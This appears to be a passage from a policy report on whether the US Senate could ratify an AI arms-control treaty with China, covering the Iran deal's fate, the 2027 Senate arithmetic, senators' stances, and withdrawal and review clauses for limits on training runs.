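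The weakest form of agreement is a political commitment, which has no legal force. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which offered relief from sanctions in return for limits and inspections. Obama did not submit it as a treaty. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Congress passed a law allowing itself to reject the deal, but in September opponents got only 58 of the 60 Senate votes needed to bring the rejection to a final vote.

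The senators' warning proved correct. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Egel and Vaynman praise the deal's "snapback" clause, which let the other parties punish Iranian violations by restoring sanctions without leaving the agreement. Iran had no similar way to punish an American withdrawal.

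A Senate vote might have made the deal harder to abandon, but Trump also left the INF Treaty, which had won 93 votes. Chinese leaders who remember both cases may doubt any American promise that depends on who is president. They may be most doubtful of unwritten promises, such as the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

### The Senate elected in 2026

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, including two senators who caucus with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Republicans will hold 44. If every senator votes, a treaty supported by all the Democrats would need 11 Republican votes. It would get 14 if the same share of Republicans supported it as voted for New START, but only three if the share matched the vote on the 1999 test ban.

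The president matters as well, because only he can submit a treaty to the Senate. If Trump negotiated one, Republican senators might follow him as they followed Reagan in 1988, in which case nearly all senators in both parties would vote for it. If he refuses to negotiate, the size of the Democratic majority makes little difference to a treaty's chances before his term ends in January 2029.

Legislation would need fewer Republican votes than ratifying a treaty. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably win 60 votes in the Senate, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Wiblin doubts that strong rules would get that many votes without another shocking AI incident. He also suggests adding AI provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto,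 such as the annual defence bill.

Senators can support rules for American companies without supporting a treaty with China. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump in September 2026 to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reported that Bernie Sanders went further, asking for a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Supporters of a treaty would still need to win over most Democratic senators.

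The Republican senator Steve Daines praised Trump's talks with Xi but said it was "very important that we continue to lead" in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, supports talks but opposes enforceable limits, because other countries could use American restraint to catch up.

People can support a treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements have often served people who wanted fewer weapons, people who wanted a more stable balance and people who wanted an advantage over the other side. An AI treaty could attract both senators who fear the technology and senators who hope to preserve the American lead. But if a president presented the treaty to Republicans as a way to keep China behind, Xi would find it harder to defend in Beijing.

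### Exit terms

Senators may accept limits more readily if the United States can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none set specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether, and that most only covered early withdrawal by individual members. For a cap on training runs, Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify when members could safely raise the cap. A member could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

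Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because developers have built a large AI data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to catch up, members would have time to leave and respond. About 72 per cent of the agreements in a sample of 86 had longer notice periods. He argues that governments change their views of AI quickly, so allowing them to leave makes them more likely to join and less likely to cheat.

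The 1999 debate gives reason not to expect too much from this. The test ban had no end date, but it allowed a country to withdraw with six months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake. Clinton had promised to consider withdrawing if the laboratories could no longer certify an essential type of warhead, but opponents doubted that any president would withdraw. In 2001 John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs whom Clinton had asked to talk to senators about the defeat, recommended that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together every ten years. A scheduled review might persuade more sceptics than a withdrawal clause, because a country can hold one without declaring a crisis.

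Exit rights also have drawbacks. Finke notes that companies might spend the fixed period preparing for its end. A country that had kept buying chips could start a large training run the day its notice expired. Leaving would let a government train what it liked, but it would not erase what foreign inspectors had learned in its data centres. Exit terms are therefore more likely to win over senators worried about binding commitments than agencies that don't want to be watched.
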